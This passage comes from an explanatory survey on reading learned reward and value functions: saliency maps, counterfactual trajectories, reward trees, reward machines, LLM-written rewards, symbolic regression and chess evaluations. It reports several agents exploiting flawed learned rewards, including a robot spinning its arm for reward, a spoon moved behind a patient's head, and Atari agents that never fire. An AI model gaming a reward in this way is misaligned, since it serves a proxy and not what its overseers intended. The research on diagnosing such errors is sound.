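In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The saliency map showed one plain error, a reward for increasing the vertical offset from the target. But the gradient for joint speed, which explains the spinning, was only slightly positive. Fast movement went with high reward slightly more often than not in the training data. Speed can grow far beyond anything in that data, and a small slope over such a large range adds up to a large reward. Tien and colleagues could see this because they also plotted each input's range under the trained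 policy. Someone with only the saliency map from before the policy was trained could easily have dismissed the speed gradient.

In the feeding task, the network had learned to reward a low signed difference between spoon and mouth, when it should have rewarded a small distance. In almost all the examples, the spoon approached from the front, where a lower difference also means a smaller distance. The difference turns negative past the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. Testing the network on one altered input with the spoon behind the head would probably have exposed this before any training. Removing irrelevant inputs, which helped greatly in the reaching task, doesn't solve the problem here because the reward can't be computed without the misleading input.

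### Showing what else the agent could have done

A person making inputs by hand may not think of the right one. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, used a program to search for them. The program takes a stretch of a trained agent's behaviour and has the agent act differently from the same starting state. It then shows a person both versions with the average reward of each. If a car driving straight gets +4 and the same car swerving gets +2, the person may suspect that the reward penalises swerving. Because the program alters whole sequences of actions, the situations it shows are guaranteed to be possible, which was not true of the grid with no goal.

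One pair fits many explanations (perhaps the penalty is for approaching the other lane), so it matters which pairs the reader sees. The program scores candidates on six criteria. It prefers short pairs that show similar events but differ greatly in reward, that are unlike the pairs already shown, and that start when the agent's policy strongly favours some actions. The alternative should also be something an agent trained on this reward might do, which the program judges by how much reward the alternative gets. The best of the search methods is an adaptation of Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. Another method, which needs less computation, departs from the original actions three times and then follows the agent's policy.

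The researchers tested this on a reward network learned from demonstrations in a grid representing a burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. A second neural network stood in for the human reader. It received 46 hand-chosen features of each trajectory, such as the time spent using an item, and learned from 800 pairs of trajectories to predict average rewards and the differences between them. The researchers measured informativeness by the correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards on new pairs. Tree search produced the most informative pairs and random choice the least. Of the six criteria, a large difference in reward was most strongly associated with informativeness.

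The correlation was at most 0.60, or about 36% of the variance. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the features may have lost information, or that 800 pairs were too few. The reward network was also noisy and often gave different rewards to apparently similar situations. The measure is somewhat harsh, since a reader who understood everything about the reward except its potential shaping could still score poorly.

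This experiment tests score prediction with a machine as the reader. It shows that the pairs contain usable information about the reward. People might not be able to extract that information, since few would work through 800 pairs with 46 features each. The experiment covers one reward function in one environment.

### Altered inputs in robotics

Recent robotics work has used altered inputs more than heat maps. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on simulated comparisons in which the robot should handle the larger of two cubes. In the picking task, the larger cube was always red. A model working from images chose correctly in 83.3% of test pairs, but only 16.7% after the researchers swapped the colours. The two figures add up to 100%, as expected if the model relied only on colour. In a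 pulling task, accuracy fell from 100% to 5.3%.

Their remedy is to collect a reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's internal space, and training pushes the reward model to base its prediction of the choice on differences along that direction. When the model learned four tasks together, accuracy on picking after the swap was 53.3% without reasons and 96.0% with them. The reasons were computer-generated and always correct, whereas human reasons would not always be. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), the robot itself detects features that the demonstrations left unclear, names them in plain language and asks for demonstrations that cover them. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, this recovered the intended reward better than random requests did.

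General-purpose reward models for robots are much larger than the networks above, but the same kind of test works on them. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined Robometer, which scores a robot's performance from camera frames and a written instruction. When they kept the recordings but changed the instruction from the middle drawer to the upper one, Robometer still gave higher scores to the runs that opened the middle drawer. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes such instruction changes in a benchmark of 35 tasks and shows a case where a model's progress estimate rises while the recording plays backwards.

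Luo and colleagues also took on the problem that Michaud and colleagues had left open, namely which errors will affect the policy. With the KL penalty, the ideal result of training is the initial policy with each possible run τ reweighted by its score:

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

If β is large, training changes the policy only slightly, and an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds that of the runs it can replace. On the drawer task, successes averaged 0.64 and openings of the wrong drawer averaged 0.61. The average across all runs was only 0.32 because most failures accomplished little. Both outcomes should therefore become more common, and they did. Success rose from 17% to 27%, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 14% to 25%. Training on the simulator's signal for task completion raised success by 14 percentage points and left wrong-drawer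 failures roughly unchanged.

The second task was to stack a cube that had a decoy beside it. Before training, the researchers predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. Stacks of the decoy rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

This check needs far fewer runs than training does, but someone has to think of "wrong drawer" as a category and label the runs. It also relies on runs of the initial policy, and Luo and colleagues note that full training can create new behaviour. For example, if the initial policy never spins the arm, there are no spinning runs to score.

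## Can a reward be learned as a formula, a tree or a program instead?

The previous section covered ways to work out what a trained neural network rewards. Developers can instead restrict the reward to a readable form before fitting it, so that training produces a formula, a tree or a program. Richer forms can express preferences that simple ones can't, but they take longer to read.

### Weighted sums

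The simplest readable form is a weighted sum of input features. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, use one for a task called Follow, in which a jet has to turn onto another aircraft's path and stay with it:

$$R_{\text{follow}} = -(\text{distance} + 0.05 \times \text{closing speed} + 10 \times \text{up error})$$

Closing speed is negative when the two aircraft are getting closer, and up error is the angle between their upward axes. The weights show the trade-offs directly. For example, one more unit of up error lowers the reward as much as ten more units of distance.

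In another task, Chase, the jet pursues an aircraft that flies erratically and should keep a distance of 20 from it. A weighted sum can't express this using distance alone, because the reward would always rise or always fall as the distance grows. An engineer could add the difference between the distance and 20 as a feature, but would have to know the target distance in advance. A sudden penalty below a safe altitude raises the same problem. Neural networks can learn such patterns without this help, but they are hard to read. Bewley and colleagues therefore propose decision trees as a compromise.

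### How a reward tree comes out of preferences

A decision tree sorts each step of a flight through yes-or-no questions, such as "is the altitude below 50?", until it reaches a leaf with a fixed reward. Each question involves one feature, so a reader can trace any reward to a few comparisons. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced a way to learn such trees from people's choices.

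People compare whole flights, but the tree must assign a reward to each step. Finding the best questions and rewards together would take too much computation, so the method works in four stages. The version described here is from the 2023 aircraft study.

The first stage estimates a return for each flight as a whole, without using the individual steps. It chooses the returns that best fit the preferences under the Bradley–Terry model. For example, if flights P and Q each last 20 steps and the judge prefers P, the estimated returns might be −10 for P and −40 for Q.

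The second stage spreads each return evenly over the flight's steps, which gives −0.5 per step for P and −2 for Q. The reward of a leaf is the average over all the steps that fall into it:

$$r_{\text{leaf}} = \frac{\sum_i n_i\, g_i / T_i}{\sum_i n_i}$$

Here $g_i$ is the estimated return of flight i, $T_i$ is its length, and $n_i$ is the number of its steps in the leaf. If P spent 2 steps below altitude 50 and Q spent 8, the low-altitude leaf gets (2 × −0.5 + 8 × −2) / 10 = −1.7. The leaf for all other steps gets (18 × −0.5 + 12 × −2) / 30 = −1.1.

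The third stage grows the tree. The program tries every leaf, feature and threshold, and adds the question that leaves the fewest wrongly predicted preferences. Without the altitude question, every step would get −1.25 and the two flights would tie at −25. With it, P totals −23.2 and Q totals −26.8, so the tree ranks P higher, as the judge did. The program stops when no single question helps or when the tree has 100 leaves. Bewley and Lecue's original version instead chose questions that made the returns within each leaf as similar as possible. That technique is standard, but it is only loosely connected to predicting preferences correctly.

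The fourth stage prunes the tree. The program removes questions one at a time until a single leaf remains, then picks the version that best balances wrong predictions against the number of leaves.

Spreading the return evenly is crude. If the judge disliked Q because it rolled violently, and it happened to roll at low altitude, the method would still assign part of the low return to the low-altitude leaf. But Bewley and Lecue found that this method gave more stable trees than the more complicated alternatives they tried.

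### Trees against networks in a flight simulator

The aircraft study had a practical motive. Expert pilots recognise good handling when they see it but can't always explain what makes it good, and a readable model of their judgement could help with training. For this first test, though, Bewley and colleagues replaced the pilots with formulas, so that they could compare each tree with the truth. The formula for Chase was

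$$R_{\text{chase}} = -\left(|\text{distance} - 20| + 10 \times \text{sight error} + 5 \times |\text{roll}| + 100 \times [\text{altitude} < 50]\right)$$

Sight error is the angle between the direction of the jet's nose and the direction to the other aircraft. The square bracket equals 1 when the altitude is below 50 and 0 otherwise. A third task, Land, used a formula with 15 terms. The researchers selected 30 candidate features for the trees with the help of aerospace engineers.

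Each run used 1,000 comparisons among 200 flights. The agent flew while the reward was still being fitted, so better flights entered the data as the agent improved. A neural reward model with three layers of 256 units learned under the same conditions. The table shows how much worse the resulting agents flew than agents using the judge's formula directly. A score of 0 means they flew equally well, 1 means they flew no better than random, and a negative score means they flew better. Each score is the median of ten runs.

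| Task | Neural network | Tree | Tree with the original growth rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

With the new growth rule, trees of about 20 leaves lost 4% to 12% of the improvement over random flying. The loss was largest on Follow, which has the simplest formula. A weighted sum changes smoothly, and a tree can only approximate it in steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest the gap shrinks as the true reward becomes less linear, but acknowledge that this needs more experiments.

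On Follow and Land, the trees predicted the judge's choices better than the networks did, but agents trained on the trees flew worse. Choosing the reward model with the higher accuracy on preferences would therefore have produced the worse agent. The tree-trained agents probably flew worse because every step in a leaf gets the same reward, so an agent's reward doesn't increase as it improves until it crosses a threshold.

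The researchers also tested trees and networks on worse data. Both still worked with only a quarter of the comparisons, and with judges who chose the wrong flight up to about 20% of the time. They also worked fairly well when judges gave too little weight to the early part of a flight. Networks did better than trees in most of these tests, but their lead usually shrank as the data got worse.

### Reading the tree for Chase

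The best tree for Chase had 17 leaves, and its rewards had a correlation of 0.903 with the judge's over all the training flights.

| Judge's formula | Learned tree |
|---|---|
| Large penalty below altitude 50 | Low reward below altitude 50 |
| Lower sight error is better | Lower sight error is better |
| Distance 20 is best | No distinction between distances below 43.3 |
| Closing speed doesn't matter | Penalty for falling behind |

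The tree has the altitude rule exactly right, and agents trained on it broke that rule in only 8 of 500 flights. The tree also penalizes falling behind, which the formula does not, but this penalty may help learning as reward shaping does. Agents trained on this tree flew slightly better than agents trained on the formula. The preferred distance of 20 is missing, perhaps because too few comparisons depended on it, so someone who read only the tree would not know that the judge minded when the jet came closer than 20.

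The tree also lets readers trace a reward back to its evidence. One leaf gives a high reward for being more than 73 away from the target, which makes little sense. That leaf contains only one step, from a flight that was otherwise among the ten best. The low-altitude leaf is better supported, with 30 steps from four flights. In all 49 comparisons between a flight that visited this leaf and one that visited the neighbouring leaf, the judge preferred the flight that stayed higher. The researchers knew of no way to get a similarly compact explanation from a neural network.

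### Trees that learn their own questions

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, tried to do without a list of features. Each question in their trees is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the answer is a probability of going left:

$$p_{\text{left}}(x) = \sigma\left(\beta\,(w \cdot x + b)\right)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharp the decision is. Because small changes in the weights w produce small changes in the reward, training can adjust the whole tree at once, as with a neural network.

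These trees can give a reward in two ways. The soft reward is the average of all leaf values, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. The hard reward is the value of the most probable leaf. If a situation goes to a leaf worth 1 with probability 0.6 and to a leaf worth 0 with probability 0.4, its soft reward is 0.6 and its hard reward is 1. Only the hard reward comes from a single path of decisions that a reader can follow.

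The first test was CartPole, in which a cart on a track has to balance a pole. The true reward was 1 as long as the pole stayed within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stayed within 2.4 units of the centre. A tree with three questions, learned from 2,000 comparisons, relied mostly on the pole's angle. It had no clear boundary for the cart's position, because in the training data the pole usually fell long before the cart went too far. Agents trained on the tree's hard reward got the maximum score of 200 when the cart started near the centre. When it started at the edge of the permitted range, they scored about 8, compared with 172 for agents trained on the true reward. Agents trained on a neural reward model, which had the same fault, scored about 21. Kalra and Brown could see the missing boundary in the tree before training an agent, but they had to train one to discover the network's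 fault.

The next environments were grids in which every square showed a handwritten digit and the digit was the reward. The inputs were 28 × 28 pixel images.

| Test | Soft tree | Hard tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–3, correct preferences | 96.5% | 94.1% | 99.2% |
| Digits 0–3, share of best possible return | 98.1% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Digits 0–9, correct preferences | 90.8% | 81.8% | 92.4% |
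| Digits 0–9, share of best possible return | 97.3% | 92.9% | 97.7% |

The soft trees did nearly as well as the networks, and most of the loss came from restricting the trees to a single path. These trees could give any reward between a minimum and a maximum. When each leaf was instead limited to a fixed list of rewards, the agents' share of the best possible return fell to 72% on the small grid and 80% on the large one.

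For the digits 0 to 3, the tree had three questions, and pictures of their weights showed recognisable strokes, such as the vertical line of a 1. The ten-digit tree had 15 questions, and Kalra and Brown found it hard to work out how it sorted the images.

The last test used two Atari games, Breakout and Beam Rider. The best trees, judged by their average score over the middle half of runs, reached 29.3 in Breakout and 94.9 in Beam Rider, while a neural reward model reached 48.9 and 254.9. In both games the best tree used soft rewards, so its rewards could not be read from a single path. Kalra and Brown suspect that hard rewards change too rarely to guide learning in complex games. As with shaping, a reward that helps an agent learn is often harder to read than one that only marks success.

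Kalra and Brown still found mistakes in the trees by looking at the frames most and least likely to go left at each question. The Breakout tree rewarded missing bricks, when the true reward was for hitting them. The Beam Rider tree gave a high reward when a shot was about to hit an enemy and a reward of 0 once it had hit. The screen flashes yellow both when an enemy explodes and when the player loses a life, and the tree seems not to distinguish the two. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained on the neural reward did the same, but in that case nobody had predicted it.

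### Rewards with a memory

Weighted sums and trees usually score one step at a time, but some tasks need a record of what has already happened. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must visit the left office, then the right office, then return to its starting place. Arriving at the starting place should earn 10 at the end of this tour and nothing before that, so the robot's position alone can't determine the reward.

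A reward machine solves this with an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them.

| Current state | Condition | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Robot is in the left office | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | Robot is in the right office | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Robot is at the starting place | 10 | 3 (finished) |

In all other cases the reward is 0 and the state stays the same. A robot that goes to the right office first gets no reward, because the machine is still in state 0.

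Older reward machines needed a separate program, which someone had to write for each environment, to detect events such as "robot is in the left office". In a symbolic reward machine, each condition is a formula over the raw inputs. The formula for the left office is a pair of ranges for the robot's coordinates.

Krug and Neider also learn the machine from experience. Their program starts with a one-state machine and trains an agent with it. Whenever the machine's reward differs from the environment's, the program stores that episode and uses a constraint solver to find the smallest machine that reproduces every stored episode exactly. A person supplies the possible conditions in one version, while in the other the program gets only a template ("each coordinate lies between two numbers") and finds the numbers itself.

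On a grid, both versions found machines that give the right reward in every possible episode. One had three states instead of the original four, but it is still correct because the episode ends with the last reward, so the fourth state never matters. When the robot could move continuously and the program had only the template, the learned boundaries of the left office were within about 0.002 of the true ones. Agents with a reward machine did much better than a neural agent that could see the last 100 positions but had no machine.

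These results don't carry over directly to learning from people, because the method recovers a rule that already exists in the environment's code, and a preference learner has to reconstruct one that nobody has written down. The program is also given the exact reward at every step, and the machine has to reproduce all of these rewards, so a single wrong number in the data would become part of the machine.

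### Rewards written by language models

Program code can express everything covered so far, including sums, thresholds and memory. *Eureka* (2023) used a language model, GPT-4, to write rewards as code. GPT-4 received the source code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, and wrote several reward functions in Python. The system trained an agent on each one, gave GPT-4 a summary of how the training went, and had it write improved versions.

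The resulting rewards matched or beat rewards written by human experts on all nine tasks in one collection and on 15 of 20 in another, or 83% overall. Most correlated only weakly with the human rewards. *Eureka* takes this as evidence that the system found new principles of reward design, some of which may contradict human intuition. The weak correlation alone doesn't show that, because shaping can also make two equivalent rewards look unrelated. Either way, an expert who checked the code against their own expectations might well have rejected a reward that worked better than theirs.

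Other systems from the same period used code differently. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), Text2Reward uses human feedback to revise its programs and matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks. Language to Rewards uses a reward function to pass instructions from a language model to a robot's controller.

Later work has mostly changed how to search for better code. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the candidate programs in a search tree and explores the promising branches further. *R²E* (2026) gives different roles to parallel copies of the language model, on the grounds that earlier systems drew all their candidates in the same way. *EvoNav* (2026) applies the idea to robot navigation, starting from an existing simplified reward. It represents rewards as Python code partly because code makes their components explicit.

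These methods need no human comparisons, but they need a measure of success to choose between programs, and they take a lot of computation. Eureka generates 16 candidates per round by default, so five rounds would take 80 training runs. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids reinforcement learning by having a language model rewrite the robot's controller after each attempt. This takes much less computation but performs somewhat worse on tasks that benefit from long training.

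### Finding out what went wrong

Readable rewards are most clearly useful when something goes wrong. Bewley and Lecue collected about 600 comparisons from 62 people for each of four simple tasks, which took roughly an hour of human time per task. Agents trained with trees learned from these comparisons did well on two tasks, landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but not on the other two.

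In one failure, a car that had to drive to a goal sometimes drove straight ahead even though the goal was behind it. The tree's first splits sensibly gave the highest reward for being within 1.16 of the goal and a smaller one for being within 5.84. But the tree also penalised leaving a narrow strip around the car's starting line and gave some reward for facing away from the goal. The car always started facing right, so it reached the goal most often when the goal was also on the right. Most of the successful examples therefore showed it driving straight ahead, and the tree learned to reward that. Varying the starting direction or balancing the examples might fix this.

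In another experiment, one person gave feedback while a spacecraft learned to land. When the reward tree was fixed after 100 flights, it rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, and the craft crashed. Spreading the same number of comparisons over more of the training produced a tree that penalised descending faster than 0.55, and the craft landed softly. This change in the reward can be read directly from the two trees.

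Diagnosing a similar error in the previous section's neural networks took a heat map, a guess and specially constructed inputs. In a readable reward, some errors are still easier to see than others. Anyone who knows the task can spot a rule that rewards facing away from the goal, but readers notice a missing rule only if they expect it to be there. Kalra and Brown noticed the missing track boundary because they had written the true reward. A pilot reading the Chase tree would have to remember unprompted that the jet can come too close. People also make mistakes with rewards that are entirely readable. Once an error is found, the tree still has to be repaired, which Kalra and Brown leave to future work.

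### A formula is only as readable as its terms

The easily readable rewards in these experiments all use terms that somebody had already made readable. Engineers supplied distance and altitude, the office robot had coordinates, and GPT-4 wrote code with variables that programmers had named. The 30 aircraft features covered everything in the judges' formulas, so a tree could in principle get the right answer. If the judges had cared about noise over a nearby town, no tree built from these features could have shown it.

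A readable structure helps much less without named terms. Each question in the digit trees is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, which a person can understand only if the weights happen to form a picture. The questions in the Atari trees are small neural networks, so readers have to look at sorted frames and guess what the frames have in common, much as they would with a heat map.

For a good answer in prose, nobody has a list like the one the engineers made. A developer could write

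$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{accuracy} + \text{clarity} - 0.01 \times \text{words}$$

A simple program can count the words, but accuracy and clarity need a judge, which will be another neural network if the scoring is automatic. The formula then shows how the two judgements combine, but not what makes an answer count as accurate. Some reward models for language consist of named scores, and they have this problem too.

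There is still a good case for using readable models wherever possible. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) urges developers to use interpretable models in the first place. In *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022), Bewley, Lawry and colleagues apply this concern to rewards, arguing that if people can't interpret even an agent's objective, they have almost no chance of understanding where its behaviour comes from or whether it matches what they want.

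This argument is convincing for aircraft handling. Mistakes can kill people, the inputs have clear names, and the trees lost only a little performance while providing an altitude rule that an engineer can check before the first flight. It is less convincing for Atari, where the best trees performed much worse than the network and no longer had a single readable path. For language, the option that Rudin recommends barely exists. A developer who allowed only readable terms would have to count words, headings and links, and the resulting reward would be easy to understand but would favour long answers full of headings.

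## Can a value function be read?

Suppose a motor has to swing a pendulum upright but is too weak to lift it in one go. The reward can be written simply as minus the pendulum's angle from upright. The value function is harder to write down because the expected return also depends on how many more swings the pendulum needs, which in turn depends on its weight, the friction and the motor's strength. Researchers have nevertheless tried to write value functions as formulas, with the pendulum as one of their test cases.

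### Searching for a formula

Symbolic regression searches for an equation that fits a set of data. Makke and Chawla (2023), in *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression*, explain it with measurements of the force between two charged particles. A weighted sum of the charges and their distance is easy to read but unlikely to be accurate. A neural network will probably fit well, but nobody can read the relationship from its weights. Ideally, symbolic regression returns Coulomb's law, $k q_1 q_2 / r^2$, which is accurate and short.

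The search usually represents each equation as a tree, with operations such as "multiply" at the branching points and variables or constants at the ends. In genetic programming, a program starts with a population of random trees and changes them over many generations by altering part of one tree or swapping parts between two, keeping the trees that fit the data best. According to Makke and Chawla, this method can be very accurate but performs poorly on data with many variables.

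For Coulomb's law, the program has measured forces to fit. Nobody has a list of correct values for a pendulum. What we do have is the Bellman equation, which the best possible value function must satisfy:

$$V(x) = \max_u \left[ r(x,u) + \gamma V(x') \right]$$

The value of a situation x equals the reward for the best action u plus the discounted value of the situation x′ that u leads to. In *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Kubalík, Žegklitz and colleagues (2019) tried three ways of finding a formula that satisfies this equation. All three require a simulator and a reward written in advance, so only the value function has to be learned.

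The direct method evolves formulas and scores each one by the average gap between the two sides of the equation over a sample of situations.

In each round, symbolic value iteration computes the right-hand side with the previous round's formula, which gives a fixed target for each situation, and then searches for a new formula that fits those targets. On the A-B-C map, we can write position as x, with A at 0 and B at 1, and start with V = 0 everywhere. The first round's targets are 0 for A and 1 for B, and the formula V = x fits them. In the second round, the target for A is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the target for B is still 1, so the new formula is V = 0.9 + 0.1x, which stays the same in later rounds.

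Symbolic policy iteration uses the previous formula only to choose the best action in each situation. It then searches for a formula in which V(x) − γV(x′) equals the reward for that action. When the previous formula is V = x, the best actions are to step from A to B and from B to C. The new formula must therefore satisfy V(A) − 0.9V(B) = 0 and V(B) = 1, which again gives V = 0.9 + 0.1x.

Kubalík and colleagues suspect that the direct method struggles because the candidate formula appears on both sides of the equation. A change that improves V at one state also changes the target for every state that leads to it, so the search has no fixed target. Value iteration avoids this by keeping the targets fixed. Policy iteration keeps V on both sides but drops the maximum. Each formula is a weighted sum of evolved terms, so without the maximum the program can find the best weights by ordinary least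 squares.

### Four control problems

The researchers tested the methods on four tasks, each with two genetic programming algorithms and 30 runs per combination. The table shows how many of the 30 runs found a formula that succeeded from every starting situation. Each cell gives the counts for the two algorithms, always in the same order.

| Task | Direct | Policy iteration | Value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
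| Hold a motor at a set speed despite friction | 11 / 0 | 22 / 28 | 30 / 30 |
| Swing up a pendulum with one link | 0 / 0 | 27 / 17 | 28 / 29 |
| Swing up a pendulum with two links | 0 / 0 | 4 / 5 | 4 / 2 |
| Move a steel ball with two magnets | 27 / 5 | 30 / 16 | 30 / 4 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods work. The formulas don't improve steadily from round to round, so the researchers kept all of them and counted the most successful one from each run, which they chose using the same simulations that produced the figures.

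The direct method did well on the magnets, which doesn't fit the idea that the equation is simply too hard to solve directly. Kubalík and colleagues attribute this result to the task, because a rough approximation of the value function is enough to position the ball, whereas the pendulum needs very precise values in certain regions.

On the two-link pendulum, even the best combination succeeded fully in only 5 of 30 runs. But the conventional method used for comparison, which stores values on a grid of points, reached the goal from only 3 of 13 starting positions. Its grid, with 11 points along each of four dimensions, was probably too coarse.

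A formula can also control a system well without accurately predicting future reward. On the motor task with the first algorithm, the direct method's formulas came closer to satisfying the Bellman equation than those from value iteration, with a typical error of 0.30 compared with 2.57. Yet the direct method succeeded in only 11 of 30 runs, while value iteration succeeded in all 30. One reason this can happen is that the controller only compares values. Adding 50 to the value of every situation changes no decision, but with a discount factor of 0.95, it adds 2.5 to the gap between the two sides of the equation.

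### What the pendulum formula looks like

The published example for the one-link pendulum has 100 numerical parameters and 16 terms added together, counting the constant. It begins with

$$1.7 \times 10^{-5}\,(10x_2 - 12x_1 + 47)(0.043x_2 - 3.5x_1 + 11)^3$$

where $x_1$ is the angle and $x_2$ the speed of rotation. The formula passes the calculation test, at least for a patient reader. With the pendulum upright and at rest ($x_1 = \pi$, $x_2 = 0$), it gives about −1.1. With the pendulum hanging down at rest, it gives about −13.7. The upright value should be 0, since there is no penalty left to pay, but the printed coefficients are rounded.

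The value function does less well on the meaning test. One term, $-2\sqrt{(x_1 - 3.1)^2 + 1}$, contributes only −2 when the pendulum is upright, although it peaks almost exactly there and a reader might take it for the goal. The four largest contributions are +23, −18.3, −14.5 and +11.2, which nearly cancel. None of these four terms peaks at the goal, and no single term represents "needs another swing". A reader can see that upright is better than hanging down, but that was already clear from the task.

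Kubalík and colleagues call their value functions compact and human-readable. The functions are certainly compact compared with the grid used for comparison, which has 961 parameters, and two neural networks from other work, which have 3,791 and 122,101. But a formula with few parameters can still be hard to read, and the researchers did not ask anyone to read one. The abstract of the later journal version, *Symbolic Regression Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Kubalík, Derner and colleagues, 2021), no longer uses the word "human-readable". It describes the value functions as compact, mathematically tractable and easy to plug into other algorithms, and reports better results than a neural-network alternative.

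An engineer can differentiate a formula, find its peaks and perhaps prove that a controller is stable, even without intuition for the individual terms. The main drawback is the computation required. On a desktop computer, a single run took a few minutes for the motor and about 24 hours for the two-link pendulum. The number of sample situations on a regular grid also grows exponentially with the number of variables.

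### Formulas and programs since 2025

In control theory, *Hessian-augmented Supervised Learning for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2026) fits polynomials to value functions, using data on their slopes and curvature as well as the values themselves. The control rule then follows from the fitted function by algebra. Slopes are useful because, as in the motor example, control depends on how values differ between neighbouring situations.

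Elsewhere, researchers have mostly made the policy readable but not the value function. Many reinforcement learning systems train two parts together, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates values. In *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use a set of rules for the actor and a neural network for the critic, and match or beat representative methods in seven environments. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Load Balancing using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) divides the two parts the same way, with an actor built from functions of one variable that can be turned into formulas. *Kozax* (2025) evolves a formula for the policy and needs no value function.

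This makes sense for users, since only the actor controls the finished system and developers can discard the critic after training. But rules for acting don't show what the agent expected to gain from following them.

A value function can also be written as a readable program. In classical planning, a planner searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and a heuristic estimates how many actions remain. If every action gives a reward of -1 and there is no discounting, the perfect heuristic is the best policy's value function with the sign reversed. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) had language models write heuristics as Python programs. For each of eight kinds of problem, they requested 25 programs, tested them on training tasks and kept the best one.

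With programs from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, the planner solved 373 of 720 test tasks, compared with 243 when it used a standard general-purpose heuristic. The test tasks were much larger than the training tasks. For example, the largest block-stacking task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in testing. The planner solved more block-stacking tasks with the programs than with the standard heuristic (66 versus 24), but fewer tasks in a domain called Floortile (4 versus 10).

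The code works with named objects and comes with a written explanation, which the prompt asks for. It should be easier to follow than the pendulum formula, though a reader still has to check that the explanation matches the code. A mistake in the estimate does limited damage because the planner checks every step, so a bad heuristic can only slow the search for a plan or keep the planner from finding one.

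### Counting pieces in chess

People have long written readable value functions for chess. The reward is just 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so everything else in the evaluation of a position is a forecast of the result.

The best-known chess evaluation counts pieces, with 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. If White has a king and rook and Black has a king and bishop, the count is 5 − 3 = +2 for White. This ending is normally a draw between good players, but a beginner with the bishop may well lose it, so the right forecast depends on who is playing. The count also ignores where the pieces stand. If Black can take the rook on the next move, the count drops to −3, but the game is then a draw because a king and bishop cannot checkmate a lone king.

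Chess programs account for a threatened rook by looking several moves ahead and evaluating the resulting positions. Stockfish, a leading open-source program, long evaluated these positions with a function written by hand. The function summed terms for material, piece mobility, king safety, pawn structure and many other features, with different weights for the middlegame and endgame. Contributors tuned the weights by playing huge numbers of test games. Each term had a name, although few people could have calculated a position's total in their heads.

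In August 2020 the project added a small neural network as an alternative. The network takes the positions of the pieces relative to each king as input and has more than ten million weights. Its developers trained it on evaluations from Stockfish's searches, so it learned to estimate directly what the older function could find only by searching several moves ahead. The project's own tests showed a gain of about 90 Elo points, equivalent to scoring about 63% against the old version. Stockfish 12, released that September, was the first official version to include the network.

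The hand-written evaluation stayed in the program for a few more years, mainly for positions in which one side was far ahead. The developers deleted it in July 2023. According to their notes, it made up roughly a quarter of the code but by then added only about 2 Elo points. Chess players therefore gave up a readable value function for a stronger one. They had little reason to regret this, because a wrong evaluation can at worst lose them a game.

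Since Stockfish 15.1, released in December 2022, an evaluation of +1 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, rather than an advantage of one pawn. This description of a value is unusually clear because it includes both the outcome and the players.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without a hand-written evaluation or human games. One network both suggests moves and estimates the result. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) fitted piece values to the results of AlphaZero's games. With a pawn as 1, they found 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen. These are close to the traditional values, and they make a rook worth 2.3 pawns more than a bishop.

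The same study trained AlphaZero on variants of chess. In one variant, pawns could advance two squares from anywhere on the board, and the value of a rook fell to about 3.6 pawns. The reward was still 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but pawns had become more useful for winning. Someone who took piece values to represent AlphaZero's goal would have wrongly concluded that the goal had changed.

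Piece values fitted in this way summarise AlphaZero's games but don't show how its network evaluates a position. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined the network itself. They used Stockfish's old hand-written terms as a list of human concepts and computed each one for many positions. For each layer of the network, they then fitted a probe, a simple function trained to predict the concept from the network's internal activity. The probes could recover many of the concepts, and repeating the process at different points in training showed when each one appeared. Separately, the researchers fitted AlphaZero's value estimates with a weighted sum of human concepts. Material became important early in training, while subtler concepts such as king safety and mobility gained weight later.

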